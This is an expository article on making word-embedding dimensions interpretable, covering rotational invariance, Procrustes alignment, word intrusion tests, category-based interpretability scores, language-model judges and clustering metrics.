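# Making word embeddings interpretable, and how the results can mislead

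## Word embeddings and why their dimensions have no fixed meaning

A word embedding gives each word in a vocabulary a vector, which is a list of usually 50 to 300 numbers. Software computes these numbers from a large collection of text, called a corpus, using only information about which words occur near each other. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors. Since the early 2010s, programs for text classification, question answering and search have taken these vectors as input, and social scientists use them to study language and culture.

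A dimension of an embedding is one position in its list of numbers. If the vector for *frog* has 0.31 in position 17, nothing in the method determines what 0.31 measures. The coordinates are largely an accident of training, so anyone who wants to measure how dangerous or how expensive a word sounds has to find or build a direction in the space that represents that quality, and then check that it does. Most of the methods for this date from 2013 to 2024.

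### Neighbours, dot products and cosines

Word embeddings are based on the idea that words in similar contexts have similar meanings, which the linguist Zellig Harris proposed in the 1950s. Linguists call this the distributional hypothesis. J. R. Firth's 1957 version became the slogan "a word is characterized by the company it keeps". For example, a reader who doesn't know the word *litoria* but keeps finding it next to *pond* and *tadpole* will make a decent guess at its meaning.

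One can turn this into numbers by counting how often words appear near each other. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) gives an example from a corpus of 6 billion words. The word *solid* is 8.9 times as likely to appear near *ice* as near *steam*. For *gas* the ratio is 0.085. For *water*, which goes with both, it is 1.36, and for *fashion*, which goes with neither, it is 0.96. A word's counts already form a vector, but it has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, and most entries are zero. Embeddings compress the same information into a few hundred numbers.

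Comparing two vectors takes two operations. The dot product multiplies them position by position and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, which leaves the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, three words could have the made-up two-dimensional vectors *cat* = (4, 3), *dog* = (3, 4) and *car* = (4, −3). The dot product of *cat* and *dog* is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24. Each vector has length √(16 + 9) = 5, so the cosine is 24/(5×5) = 0.96. For *cat* and *car*, the dot product is 16 − 9 = 7 and the cosine is 7/25 = 0.28. For *dog* and *car*, both are 0.

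A word's nearest neighbours in an embedding are the words with the highest cosine similarity to it. The nearest neighbours of *frog* on Stanford NLP's GloVe project page start with *frogs* and *toad*, and later include *litoria*, *rana* and *eleutherodactylus*, which are all frog genera.

### What word2vec, GloVe and fastText optimise

Three programs account for most of the embeddings in later sections. The earliest is word2vec, which predicts neighbours instead of counting them. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, describe its best-known version, skip-gram with negative sampling. Every word gets two vectors, a word vector *w* for its appearances in the middle of the window and a context vector *c* for its appearances as somebody else's neighbour. For each pair of neighbours in the corpus, training pushes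 up the quantity

$$\log \sigma(w \cdot c) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-\,w \cdot n_i)$$

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the *nᵢ* are the context vectors of *k* words drawn at random. The first term grows when real neighbours have a large dot product. The second grows when random pairs have a small one. The random draws are there to save work: an exact probability for each neighbour would need a sum over the whole vocabulary, which can run to ten million words, whereas Mikolov and colleagues found that 2 to 5 draws suffice for a large corpus. After training, users normally keep the word vectors and throw the context vectors away.

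GloVe goes back to the counts. Write *Xᵢⱼ* for the number of times word *j* occurs near word *i*. Training minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\,\big(w_i \cdot c_j + b_i + b'_j - \log X_{ij}\big)^2$$

so the dot product of a word vector and a context vector has to match the logarithm of a count. The terms *b* absorb how common each word is. The weight *f* rises with the count until it reaches 1 at a count of 100, so that rare pairs matter less and very frequent ones cannot swamp the rest. The logarithm turns ratios into differences. Where the fit is good, *ice* minus *steam* has a dot product of about log 8.9, or 2.2, with the context vector of *solid*, and of about −2.5 with that of *gas*. This is also why subtracting word vectors can answer analogies. GloVe's published vectors are the sum of each word's two vectors, which Pennington and colleagues found to work slightly better than one of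 them alone.

The third program, fastText, looks inside the word. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, kept word2vec's objective and replaced the dot product *w · c* with a sum over fragments:

$$s(w,c) = \sum_{g \in G_w} z_g \cdot c$$

Here *G_w* contains every run of three to six characters in the word, plus the word itself, and each fragment *g* has its own vector *z_g*. The word's vector is the sum of its fragments' vectors. German *Tischtennis* (table tennis) shares fragments with *Tennis*, and a word that never occurred in the corpus still gets a vector from its fragments. The gain depends on the language. The correlation with human similarity ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.70 on one German test set but fell from 0.72 to 0.71 on a standard English set of common words.

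Counting and predicting turn out to be close relatives. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out in 2014 what word2vec's objective aims at. Collect everything that concerns one pair of words, and let *x* be their dot product. The observed co-occurrences pull *x* up and the random draws pull it down, and the two balance when

$$x = \log \frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)} - \log k$$

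The first term is the pointwise mutual information of the pair, which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. Linguists had long computed it from counts. The equality is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions to fit every pair independently. With a few hundred dimensions, the fit is approximate, and frequent pairs influence it most.

### Why the coordinates are arbitrary

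In all three formulas, the vectors appear only in dot products between a word vector and a context vector. If the word vectors are the rows of a matrix *W* and the context vectors are the rows of *C*, each of these dot products is an entry of *WCᵀ*. For any invertible matrix *S*, replacing *W* with *WS* and *C* with *C(S⁻¹)ᵀ* gives the product *WSS⁻¹Cᵀ*, which equals *WCᵀ*. This replacement can therefore change every number in the embedding without changing the fit to the corpus.

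In *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, Zobnin (2017) starts from this freedom to ask which coordinates are worth interpreting. fastText has the same freedom, because multiplying each fragment's vector by *S* also multiplies their sum, the word's vector, by *S*.

Most choices of *S* change the cosines between words, which people care about. The dot products between words are the entries of *WWᵀ*, and after the replacement they become the entries of *WSSᵀWᵀ*. These agree in general only if *SSᵀ* is the identity, which means *S* is orthogonal (a rotation or reflection). Multiplying every vector by the same constant also leaves the cosines unchanged. The table uses the invented words to show one orthogonal *S* and one that is not. It adds a context vector for *road*, rotates everything by 45 degrees, and then, separately, doubles the first coordinate of each word vector while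 halving that of the context vector.

| | Original | Rotated by 45° | First coordinate stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cat* | (4, 3) | (0.71, 4.95) | (8, 3) |
| *dog* | (3, 4) | (−0.71, 4.95) | (6, 4) |
| *car* | (4, −3) | (4.95, 0.71) | (8, −3) |
| *road* (context) | (2, −2) | (2.83, 0) | (1, −2) |
| Dot products of *cat*, *dog*, *car* with *road* | 2, −2, 14 | 2, −2, 14 | 2, −2, 14 |
| Cosine of *cat* and *dog* | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
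| Cosine of *cat* and *car* | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Cosine of *dog* and *car* | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |

Training depends only on the dot products with *road*, and that row is the same in every column. The rotation changes each coordinate but leaves the cosines unchanged. The stretch brings *car* much closer to the animals without worsening the fit.

Before the rotation, *cat* and *car* score 4 on the first coordinate and *dog* scores 3, a pattern with no obvious name. After the rotation, *car* scores 4.95 and the animals score near zero, so a reader might label the coordinate "vehicles". The rotation added no information, since the vehicle direction was already in the original space, running diagonally from the origin towards (1, −1). From here on, an axis means any direction in the space, whether or not it coincides with a dimension. A word's score on an axis is its dot product with a vector of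 length 1 pointing in that direction.

For a 300-dimensional embedding, the matrix *S* has 90,000 entries. In *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) count 44,850 of those degrees of freedom as rotations, one as a change of scale, and the other 45,149 as changes that alter the cosines. They conclude that when one embedding beats another on a test of word similarity, part of the difference may come from which of many equally good solutions the training happened to return.

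Some of this freedom is easy to remove. Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025) explain in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* that a penalty on the length of the vectors rules out everything except rotations and reflections. To remove those too, they hold as many context vectors fixed as there are dimensions. This determines every number, so parameters can be compared directly, but it doesn't give the dimensions meaning. Any set of context words works, and the choice made no difference to their results.

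*Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (Papageorgiou, 2026) proves the corresponding result for models that embed categories from a data table rather than words, and advises against interpreting the coordinate values.

In practice, training does not treat all directions quite alike. A plot of the GloVe vectors shows bands along individual dimensions, and these grow stronger for more frequent words. Stanford NLP considers the frequency trends unlikely to have a linguistic origin. A single coordinate can therefore carry some information, but part of that information may be how common the word is, which someone labeling the coordinate could mistake for meaning.

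### What happens when the embedding is retrained

If word2vec is trained twice on the same corpus with the same settings, the two sets of vectors will not match position by position, because training starts from random vectors and parallel threads update them in an uncontrolled order. The cosines between words, however, come out roughly alike. Zobnin shows that if two tables of word vectors have nearly the same dot products between words, then one is nearly the other multiplied by an orthogonal matrix. Retraining therefore gives roughly a rotated copy of the original vectors.

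The copy is rotated rather than stretched, although either would fit equally well, partly because of how training works. If all the starting vectors are rotated together, plain gradient descent takes the same steps, rotated, and ends at the rotated result. Stretching the starting vectors does not stretch the steps and the result in the same way.

Recovering the rotation is a solved problem, known as orthogonal Procrustes. Given the two tables *X* and *Y*, with the same words in the same order, the task is to find the orthogonal matrix *Q* that makes *XQ* as close as possible to *Y*. Peter Schönemann published the solution in 1966. It uses the singular value decomposition *XᵀY = UΣVᵀ*, which splits a matrix into two orthogonal parts and a diagonal one, and sets *Q = UVᵀ*. Grave, Joulin and Berthet (2018), in *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes*, report how far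 apart two embeddings remain after the best rotation. The distance was 6.1 when only the random seed changed, 7.9 with different training text, 11.2 with a different window size and 16.0 with a different algorithm. The two embeddings are therefore only approximately rotated copies of each other, and the approximation gets worse as the two runs have less in common.

*Measured or Real?* (2026) compares three training runs of the same image-recognition network by correlating each dimension of its last layer of features with the same dimension in another run. The average correlation was 0.003. After a Procrustes rotation, fitted on half of the test images and measured on the other half, it was 0.813. Without the rotation, someone checking reliability dimension by dimension would have concluded that the network learns different features each time.

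Word embeddings can differ by more than a rotation, and the difference affects individual words. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) defines the stability of a word as the share of its ten nearest neighbours that two embeddings have in common. Rotation cannot change this share, yet it is well below 100% for many words. For example, three word2vec runs that differed only in their random start gave different neighbours for *international*. In *Word Embeddings*, Rettenmeier (2020) trained more than 10,000 models with word2vec, GloVe and fastText on Wikipedia in seven languages, and found that aligning several runs and then averaging them makes the vectors more stable. Without alignment the average is meaningless. Yrjänäinen and colleagues note that an embedding fits the corpus equally well with every sign reversed, so the average over all solutions is zero.

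A label such as "Dimension 17 is about animals" can be true of one downloaded file of vectors, but it is not a finding about word2vec or English, and it will probably not hold after the next training run. A claim about an axis is more likely to hold, provided one can find the same axis again after the rotation.

### Static and contextual embeddings

word2vec, GloVe and fastText are static embeddings: each word has one vector, whatever the sentence. *Bank* gets the same numbers beside a river and in a story about a deposit, and those numbers blend the two senses. Contextual embeddings, which became common with the language models ELMo and BERT in 2018, compute a fresh vector for each occurrence of a word from the sentence around it. By 2020, Rettenmeier could write that they beat static embeddings on most tasks.

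Static embeddings have nevertheless stayed in use. In July 2025 Stanford released new GloVe vectors, the first major update since 2014. *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) lists the remaining uses as languages and settings with few resources, models that must run with little computing power, and work on interpretability. The 2014 vectors were also out of date. They had no entry for *covid*, and the new Wikipedia and newswire set has over 700,000 words that the 2014 version lacked. The new vectors work better for recognising names in recent news, but agree slightly less well with human ratings of word similarity.

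Research that treats text as evidence also still uses word embeddings, because comparing periods or communities requires one vector per word for each corpus. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026) studies how Sinhala words changed meaning by training a separate embedding for each century and rotating them all onto the 13th-century embedding, using 210 anchor words to fix the rotation. *Dialectograms* (2023) also rotates embeddings to compare communities that talk differently, and chooses the Procrustes method because it preserves the distances within each embedding. Both comparisons are possible because embeddings can be rotated freely, which also makes their individual coordinates hard to interpret.

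### Three ways to get axes with names

If the coordinates come without names, the names must come from somewhere else, and researchers have gone about it in three ways.

A researcher can choose names for the dimensions first and then map the existing vectors onto them. The researcher picks a category such as *animals*, or a scale from *small* to *large*, chooses words that exemplify it, and computes the direction those words define. Zobnin cites early work that aligned word vectors with a hand-annotated linguistic resource. The names are clear from the start, but the method will return a direction for any set of words, including words that have nothing in common.

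One can also fix the axes during training by changing the objective so that particular dimensions must carry particular content, or so that few dimensions are active for any word. For example, one version of skip-gram allows no negative numbers. Such a constraint prevents free rotation, because a rotated solution would violate it. This approach requires a new training run and may fit the corpus less well.

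The remaining way is to find axes in the finished embedding and then label them. Researchers choose the axes by a statistical criterion, such as how much the words vary along them, and a person or a language model reads the words at each end and proposes a name. Nobody has to decide in advance what the embedding contains. But the name is a guess, and people can find a theme in almost any list of words.

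## How to measure whether a dimension has a meaning

In the word intrusion test, researchers add an unrelated word to a dimension's list of words and ask people to find it. If they can, the other words share something that different readers recognise. This is a better test than asking people whether the list has a theme, because they can find one in almost any list. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) calls word intrusion the de facto evaluation of interpretability. Because it needs human judges, researchers have also invented automatic substitutes.

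### The word intrusion test

To test one dimension, researchers take the five words with the highest values in that dimension and add an intruder. The intruder should rank low in this dimension, usually in the bottom half, so that it probably doesn't fit any theme those five words share. It should also rank high in some other dimension, usually in the top 10%. Without that second condition, the intruder would often be a rare word, and judges could reject it for its oddness without looking for a theme. The researchers shuffle the six words and ask several people which one does not belong. A random guess has a one in six chance of being right.

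*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced the test for topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. In the paper's illustration, most people pick *apple* as the word that doesn't belong in *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*, but they pick more or less at random from *car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire*. A topic's score is the share of judges who pick the true intruder. Eight paid online workers judged each list. The researchers had removed proper nouns because, in early trials, judges needed too much encyclopedic knowledge.

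The test can give a low score to a topic that is mostly coherent. One topic from *New York Times* articles had the top words *committee*, *legislation*, *proposal*, *republican* and *taxis*. Seven of the eight judges picked *taxis* as the word that didn't belong, but it was one of the topic's own words, so the topic scored close to zero although its other four words are plainly about politics. Scores also tended to be lower when the words had many dictionary senses. A good fit to the corpus can't replace human judgments, because topic models that predicted unseen text better often had less coherent topics.

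Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell first applied the intruder test to word vectors in 2012. Most later versions show four top words and one intruder, which raises the chance of guessing correctly to one in five. These versions differ more in which dimensions they test. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) used three judges and 25 dimensions, taken in order of how much the words vary along them, which may not represent the others. *SPINE* (2017) used crowd workers and a random 300 of 1,000 dimensions. The 2024 study sampled 200 dimensions and let judges mark each word as fitting, not fitting or doubtful, which distinguishes a hesitant judge from a list with no theme.

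The percentages need a correction for guessing. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018), in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, gave five people one question for each of GloVe's 300 dimensions. On average they found 85 intruders, or 28%. Suppose people recognise the theme in a share *q* of the dimensions and guess among five words in the rest. Then

$$q + \frac{1-q}{5} = 0.28$$

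and *q* is 0.10. By this estimate, only about one GloVe dimension in ten has a theme that people can see. The same people found 71% of the intruders in a version of GloVe whose training had tied each dimension to a group of words from a thesaurus, which makes *q* about 0.64.

Judges can agree on a wrong answer, so agreement alone does not show that a dimension has a meaning. In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2022) tested both ends of all 512 dimensions of a word2vec embedding. Each of the 1,024 lists contained top words from one end of a dimension and an intruder, a word that did not belong with them. Three annotators found the intruder in 31% of the lists on average. All three found it in 90 lists, but in 120 lists all three chose the same wrong word. In those 120, they saw a common theme that excluded one of the dimension's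 own top words.

Musil and Mareček compared these dimensions with axes from independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical method that looks for directions in which the words are spread very unevenly. The annotators found 42% of the intruders on the ICA axes. They agreed on the right word in 190 lists and on a wrong one in 82. Most of these axes have a recognisable theme at only one end, so even a very good set of axes would score far below 100% when both ends count.

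Finding the intruder shows that a theme exists, but not that a proposed label describes it. *Word Equations* (2020) used vectors whose dimensions come with labels, and ran the test with and without the label as a hint. People did better with the hint (p = 0.040), which is some evidence that the labels fit, since a wrong label should not help people find the intruder.

### The distance ratio

Testing hundreds of dimensions on people takes time and money. The distance ratio, which later work credits to Sun, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Sparse Word Embeddings Using l1 Regularized Online Learning*, keeps the top words and the intruder but replaces the judge with a calculation. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) gives it as

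$$\text{DistRatio} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{a=1}^{d}\frac{\text{InterDist}(a)}{\text{IntraDist}(a)}$$

where *d* is the number of axes. IntraDist is the average distance between the top words of axis *a*, and InterDist is the average distance from those words to the intruder. If the top words are on average 0.8 apart and the intruder is 1.2 away from them, the ratio for that axis is 1.5. A ratio near 1 means that the intruder is no further from the top words than they are from each other.

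Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, used a ratio of this kind to judge rotated embeddings. It suits that purpose fairly well because rotation preserves the distances between words, so the ratio can change only if different words rank highest on a dimension. Comparing two separately trained embeddings is riskier, because their distances differ too.

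The weakness of this ratio is that its distances come from the same vectors whose dimensions are being tested, so it measures only whether one dimension is consistent with the embedding as a whole. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, object that such a measure may not reflect human interpretation. For example, GloVe vectors partly encode how frequent a word is. If a dimension grouped rare words that were otherwise unrelated, those words might still lie close together and far from a frequent intruder. The ratio would then be high even though a person would see no shared meaning.

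Zobnin's closely related measure gives a dimension a higher score when words form tight clusters along it. A further limit of this measure is that rotating the embeddings doesn't change the total score over all dimensions, so a rotation that raises one dimension's score must lower the combined score of the others.

### Scoring dimensions against human-made categories

Şenel and colleagues wanted a measure based on human judgement that could be applied without judges. They collected word groups that people had already made and checked whether a dimension's top words fall into one of them. They started from 168 word lists on an educational website. They dropped lists held together only by grammar, such as adverbs, and lists they thought too specific, such as Chinese New Year. They also dropped every word outside the 50,000 most frequent in English Wikipedia. The result, SEMCAT, has 110 categories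 and 6,559 different words. The categories have 91 words on average, and a word can belong to several. They are looser than a taxonomy; for example, *cooking* contains *bake*, *dough* and *oil*.

The interpretability score compares each dimension with each category. Write *Sⱼ* for the words of category *j* and *nⱼ* for their number. Write *Vᵢ⁺(m)* for the *m* words with the highest values in dimension *i*, and *Vᵢ⁻(m)* for the *m* words with the lowest. The score at the top end is

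$$IS^{+}_{i,j} = \frac{|S_j \cap V_i^{+}(\lambda n_j)|}{n_j}\times 100$$

and the score at the bottom end, *IS⁻*, uses *Vᵢ⁻* in the same way. The parameter λ controls how strict the score is. At λ = 1 a category of 20 words scores 100 only if it fills the first 20 places. Şenel and colleagues recommend λ = 5, which gives those words the first 100 places to appear in. If 6 of the 20 are there, the score is 6/20, or 30.

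Three steps turn these numbers into one score for the embedding:

$$IS_{i,j} = \max(IS^{+}_{i,j},\,IS^{-}_{i,j}), \qquad IS_i = \max_j IS_{i,j}, \qquad IS = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} IS_i$$

Each category keeps its better end, each dimension keeps its best category, and the embedding gets the average over its *D* dimensions.

Taking both maximums raises scores by chance. Suppose a dimension held random numbers for a vocabulary of 50,000 words. A category of 20 words would have an average of 0.04 words in the top 100 places, which are 0.2% of the total, and would score 0.2 on average. A category of 91 words, with 455 places to appear in, would average about 0.9. But the dimension's final score is the highest of 220, because each of the 110 categories is scored at both ends. A single chance hit adds 5 points to the score of a 20-word category. The probability of at least one hit is about 4%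 for one such category at one end, and about 55% for ten such categories across both ends.

Şenel and colleagues measured this effect by scoring random vectors next to ordinary GloVe vectors. They varied the number of categories and also tried smaller ones, keeping only the 40% of each category's words that lie closest to its centre. These are the scores for λ = 5:

| | 30 categories | 70 categories | 110 categories |
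|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, whole categories | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| GloVe, whole categories | 8.4 | 10.8 | 12.0 |
| Random vectors, 40% of each category | 4.9 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| GloVe, 40% of each category | 5.6 | 7.7 | 8.9 |

Ordinary GloVe scores 12.0 out of 100, compared with 5.1 for random numbers and 71.3 for a mapping of GloVe onto the SEMCAT categories themselves.

Şenel and colleagues argue that a complete list of human categories would give higher scores because it would miss fewer themes. They are partly right. When the number of whole categories rises from 30 to 110, GloVe gains 3.6 points and random vectors gain 0.8, so most of GloVe's gain is not due to chance. When the categories are made smaller, random vectors score higher, because each chance hit adds more to the score, while GloVe scores lower. With 30 small categories, the two scores differ by only 0.7 points. A score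 is therefore hard to interpret without the score of random vectors on the same word lists.

### Why scores from different papers don't compare

The 2017 score has an obvious flaw. Suppose a dimension has a dozen fish at the top and the word list has only one large category of animals. The dimension has a clear theme, but most of the animals are missing, so it scores badly. In 2018 Şenel and colleagues changed the formula to give credit for part of a category. If *h(m)* is the number of the category's words among the top *m* words of the dimension, the score at the top end becomes

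$$100\times\max_{n}\frac{h(\lambda n)}{n}$$

The new formula calculates a score for every size *n* from a chosen minimum up to the full category, and keeps the highest. In the earlier example, 6 of the category's 20 words were in the top 100, so the old formula gave the dimension 30. If 4 of those 6 are in the top 25, then with λ = 5 and a minimum of 5, the new formula can set *n* to 5, look at only the top 25 words and return 4/5, or 80. As printed, it can also exceed 100, since ten category words in the top 25 would give 200.

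It also lets chance raise the score much more. With a minimum of 5, one category word anywhere in the top 25 is worth 20 points. SEMCAT's words make up 13% of a 50,000-word vocabulary, so 25 words drawn at random will include about three of them. A dimension of random numbers should therefore score at least 20 nearly every time. GloVe's score of 29.23 in the 2018 paper is higher than the earlier 12.0 mostly because the scoring method changed. With a minimum of 10 instead of 5, GloVe scored 19.22.

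In the same paper, Şenel and colleagues tested a more demanding baseline than random numbers. They picked 300 words at random from the vocabulary and used each word's GloVe vector as an axis. These axes scored 47.62, far above GloVe's own dimensions, even though nobody had chosen the words to represent concepts. This is probably because the words that score highest on an axis pointing at *trout* are similar to *trout*, and similar words tend to share a category. But the new embedding's accuracy on analogies about meaning fell from 78.94% to 2.84%. A high interpretability score is therefore easy to get if the embedding doesn't have to remain useful for other purposes.

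*Learning interpretable word embeddings via bidirectional alignment of dimensions with semantic concepts* (Şenel, Şahinuç and colleagues, 2022) kept the search over sizes, but gave each embedding separate scores for the positive and negative directions instead of taking the better of each dimension's two ends. Ordinary word2vec scored 12.80 in the positive direction and 12.88 in the negative.

The similarity between this 12.80 for word2vec and the 12.0 for GloVe from 2017 doesn't show that the two are about equally interpretable, because the scores come from different formulas as well as different embeddings. Under the 2022 formula, any dimension with at least one SEMCAT word among its top 25 scores at least 20, so an average of 12.80 means that more than a third of the dimensions had no such word among their top 25. The 2022 paper also scored both embeddings with the same formula and found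 word2vec less interpretable than GloVe.

The 2022 paper also says the score correlates well with human judgement, citing the 2018 work. The evidence there is the intrusion test with five people. GloVe scored low and the retrained version scored high on both measures, so the measures rank these two very different embeddings in the same order. This doesn't show that they give similar results for individual dimensions.

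### Language models as judges

Another way to avoid the cost of human judges is to give the intrusion test to a language model. Musil and Mareček asked GPT-3.5 which of five words did not fit the group, and told it to answer in one word. They noticed that it favoured words at certain positions in the list. To cancel this out, they asked each question five times, moving the words along so that the intruder stood once in every position, and counted the intruder as found if at least three of the answers were right. They also tried GPT-4, though less extensively. Out of 1,024 lists, the judges found this many intruders:

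| Judge | word2vec dimensions | ICA axes |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, average | 317 | 426 |
| GPT-3.5 | 292 | 467 |
| GPT-4 | 273 | 524 |

All the judges ranked ICA above word2vec. GPT-3.5 also did better on axes that were the strongest for a large share of the vocabulary (r = 0.65), as one would expect if those axes carry meaning and the others are mostly noise.

These totals don't show whether the model and people found intruders in the same lists. The lists also differed, because people's contained the four highest words of each axis, while GPT-3.5's contained four drawn from the top 20. Chance levels differ too. A person who guesses finds 20% of the intruders. A model would get at least three of five answers right only about 6% of the time if it guessed afresh each time, but 20% of the time if it stuck to the same random word. Musil and Mareček consider the method a viable alternative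 to human judges but say that more work must establish which prompts and models make it reliable. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, so anyone using a current model would have to check its agreement with people again, list by list.

A language model trained on most of the web may also recognize patterns that many people would miss. For example, one of the ICA axes collected surnames of famous people whose first name is David, which many people would see as a list of unrelated surnames. This difference in knowledge is one possible reason GPT-4 found more intruders on the ICA axes than people did. Whether such an axis counts as interpretable depends on who is supposed to interpret it.

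### What all these tests leave out

The intrusion test uses only four or five words out of tens of thousands. The 2017 interpretability score covers more, but for a category of average size and λ = 5, that is still less than 1% of a 50,000-word vocabulary at each end of the dimension. None of the tests checks the order of the words in between. Suppose the top words of a dimension are *whale*, *elephant*, *skyscraper* and *mountain*, and someone labels it "size". The dimension could pass every test above and still rank *mouse* higher than *horse*. Anyone using it as a scale needs the middle to be right, because most words are there.

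The middle of a dimension can also contain information that the ends do not. In one dimension of their GloVe embedding, Şenel and colleagues found that the words in SEMCAT's *car* category averaged −0.08, almost the same as the average of −0.04 for the whole vocabulary. But the car words had a standard deviation of 0.15, against 0.35 for all words. The dimension distinguishes the car words from other words by grouping them near the centre, so a list of its top or bottom words would not show this.

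Dimensions with several themes cause a different problem. Another dimension of the same embedding was related to *housing*, *rooms* and *sciences*. In an intrusion test, this mixture can make the true intruder hard to find. The interpretability score has the opposite bias because it counts only the best category. A label based on it would mention rooms and leave out the sciences, or the reverse.

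Word lists also have gaps. People can group words by almost any property, and Şenel and colleagues mention *sun*, *lemon* and *honey*, which share a colour, and *snail*, *tractor* and *tortoise*, which are slow. A dimension that sorted words by colour or speed could be clear to a reader but score no better than random numbers if no category matched it. The axis of famous Davids would have the same problem with SEMCAT.

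There is no agreed way to decide which of these omissions matter most. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of methods for explaining language-processing models, found no consensus on how to measure interpretability. They distinguish whether an explanation is useful to people from whether it accurately reflects the model. The intrusion test addresses usefulness, but a label that makes sense of a dimension's top five words can still be wrong about the thousands ranked below them.

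## Sorting words into concepts by clustering their vectors

Researchers also judge embeddings by concept categorisation, which tests whether words of the same kind lie close together. They take nouns that people have sorted into categories, have a program group the nouns' vectors without access to those categories, and compare the two groupings. The embedding does well if *helicopter* ends up with *motorcycle* and *elephant* with *dog*. People can easily mistake a high score for evidence that individual dimensions have meanings, but the task doesn't test that.

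### Clusters, purity and chance

The clustering algorithm is usually k-means. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, *k*, which in this test is normally the number of human categories. The algorithm places *k* initial centres, assigns every word to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its words, and repeats the last two steps until no word changes cluster. The result depends on where the centres start, so *Distilling Semantic Concept Embeddings from Contrastively Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2023) reports the average of ten runs.

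The standard score is purity. For each cluster, one finds the human category that supplies the most words. Purity is the share of all words that belong to the category found for their cluster. *Categorization in the Wild* (2019) gives the formula for *N* words, clusters *Cᵢ* and human categories *Gⱼ*:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j |C_i \cap G_j|$$

Suppose the program sorts six words into the clusters {*cat*, *dog*, *car*} and {*horse*, *bus*, *truck*}. Two of the three words in the first cluster are animals, and two of the three in the second are vehicles, so purity is (2 + 2)/6, or 0.67.

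A purity of 0.67 is the lowest possible score for two clusters of three, though it sounds respectable, because any three of these words must include at least two of the same kind. Of the ten ways to split the six words into two groups of three, one gives a purity of 1 and nine give 0.67, so random splits average 0.70.

Purity also tends to rise with the number of clusters. If each of the six words gets its own cluster, purity is 1, even though the program has grouped nothing. *Categorization in the Wild* therefore also computes the reverse measure, collocation, which is based on the largest number of words from each human category that fall in one cluster. For six single-word clusters, collocation is 2/6, or 0.33. Combining the two measures penalises both splitting and lumping, but chance still contributes to both scores.

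The adjusted Rand index subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. It counts pairs of words. Out of *M* pairs, let *a* be the number that share a cluster, *b* the number that share a human category, and *s* the number that share both. Random clusters of the same sizes would give *ab/M* pairs of the last type on average, so the index is

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{s - ab/M}{\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b) - ab/M}$$

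The six words form 15 pairs. In the example, *a* and *b* are both 6, and *s* is 2 (*cat* with *dog*, and *bus* with *truck*). The value of *s* expected by chance is 6 × 6/15, or 2.4, so the index is (2 − 2.4)/(6 − 2.4), or about −0.11, which is slightly worse than random. If each word is its own cluster, *a* and *s* are 0, and so is the index. Identical groupings score 1.

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how much you learn about a word's category from knowing its cluster, with the same kind of correction for chance. It is also 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones.

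### A perfect score without a readable dimension

Rotating the word vectors doesn't change which words k-means groups together, as long as it starts from the same words. K-means uses only distances and averages. A rotation leaves the distances unchanged, and the average of the rotated vectors is the rotated average. Purity, the adjusted Rand index and AMI therefore stay the same. This is also true of clustering by cosine similarity.

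The rotation can meanwhile make every dimension unreadable. Imagine an ideal three-dimensional embedding with all animals near (1, 0, 0), all vehicles near (0, 1, 0) and all foods near (0, 0, 1). Each dimension has an obvious name, and the best three clusters are the three categories. One possible rotation moves the groups as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | (1, 0, 0) | (0.67, −0.33, 0.67) |
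| Vehicles | (0, 1, 0) | (0.67, 0.67, −0.33) |
| Foods | (0, 0, 1) | (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67) |

After the rotation, the groups are as far apart as before, so purity is still 1. But the top words of the first dimension now mix animals and vehicles, and the other two dimensions are mixed in the same way. With hundreds of dimensions, a random rotation spreads each category over nearly all of them. A space can have a perfect clustering score even when none of its dimensions is interpretable.

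The opposite can happen too. A map that is not orthogonal can change the score while leaving a dimension's meaning alone. Whitening, which researchers often apply before independent component analysis, is such a map. This example uses four words and two clusters:

| | Original | First coordinate halved | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cat* | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| *dog* | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 2) |
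| *car* | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| *bus* | (4, 3) | (2, 3) | (2, 2) |
| Best clusters | *cat* + *dog*, *car* + *bus* | *cat* + *car*, *dog* + *bus* | tie between the two |
| Purity | 1 | 0.5 | 1 or 0.5 |

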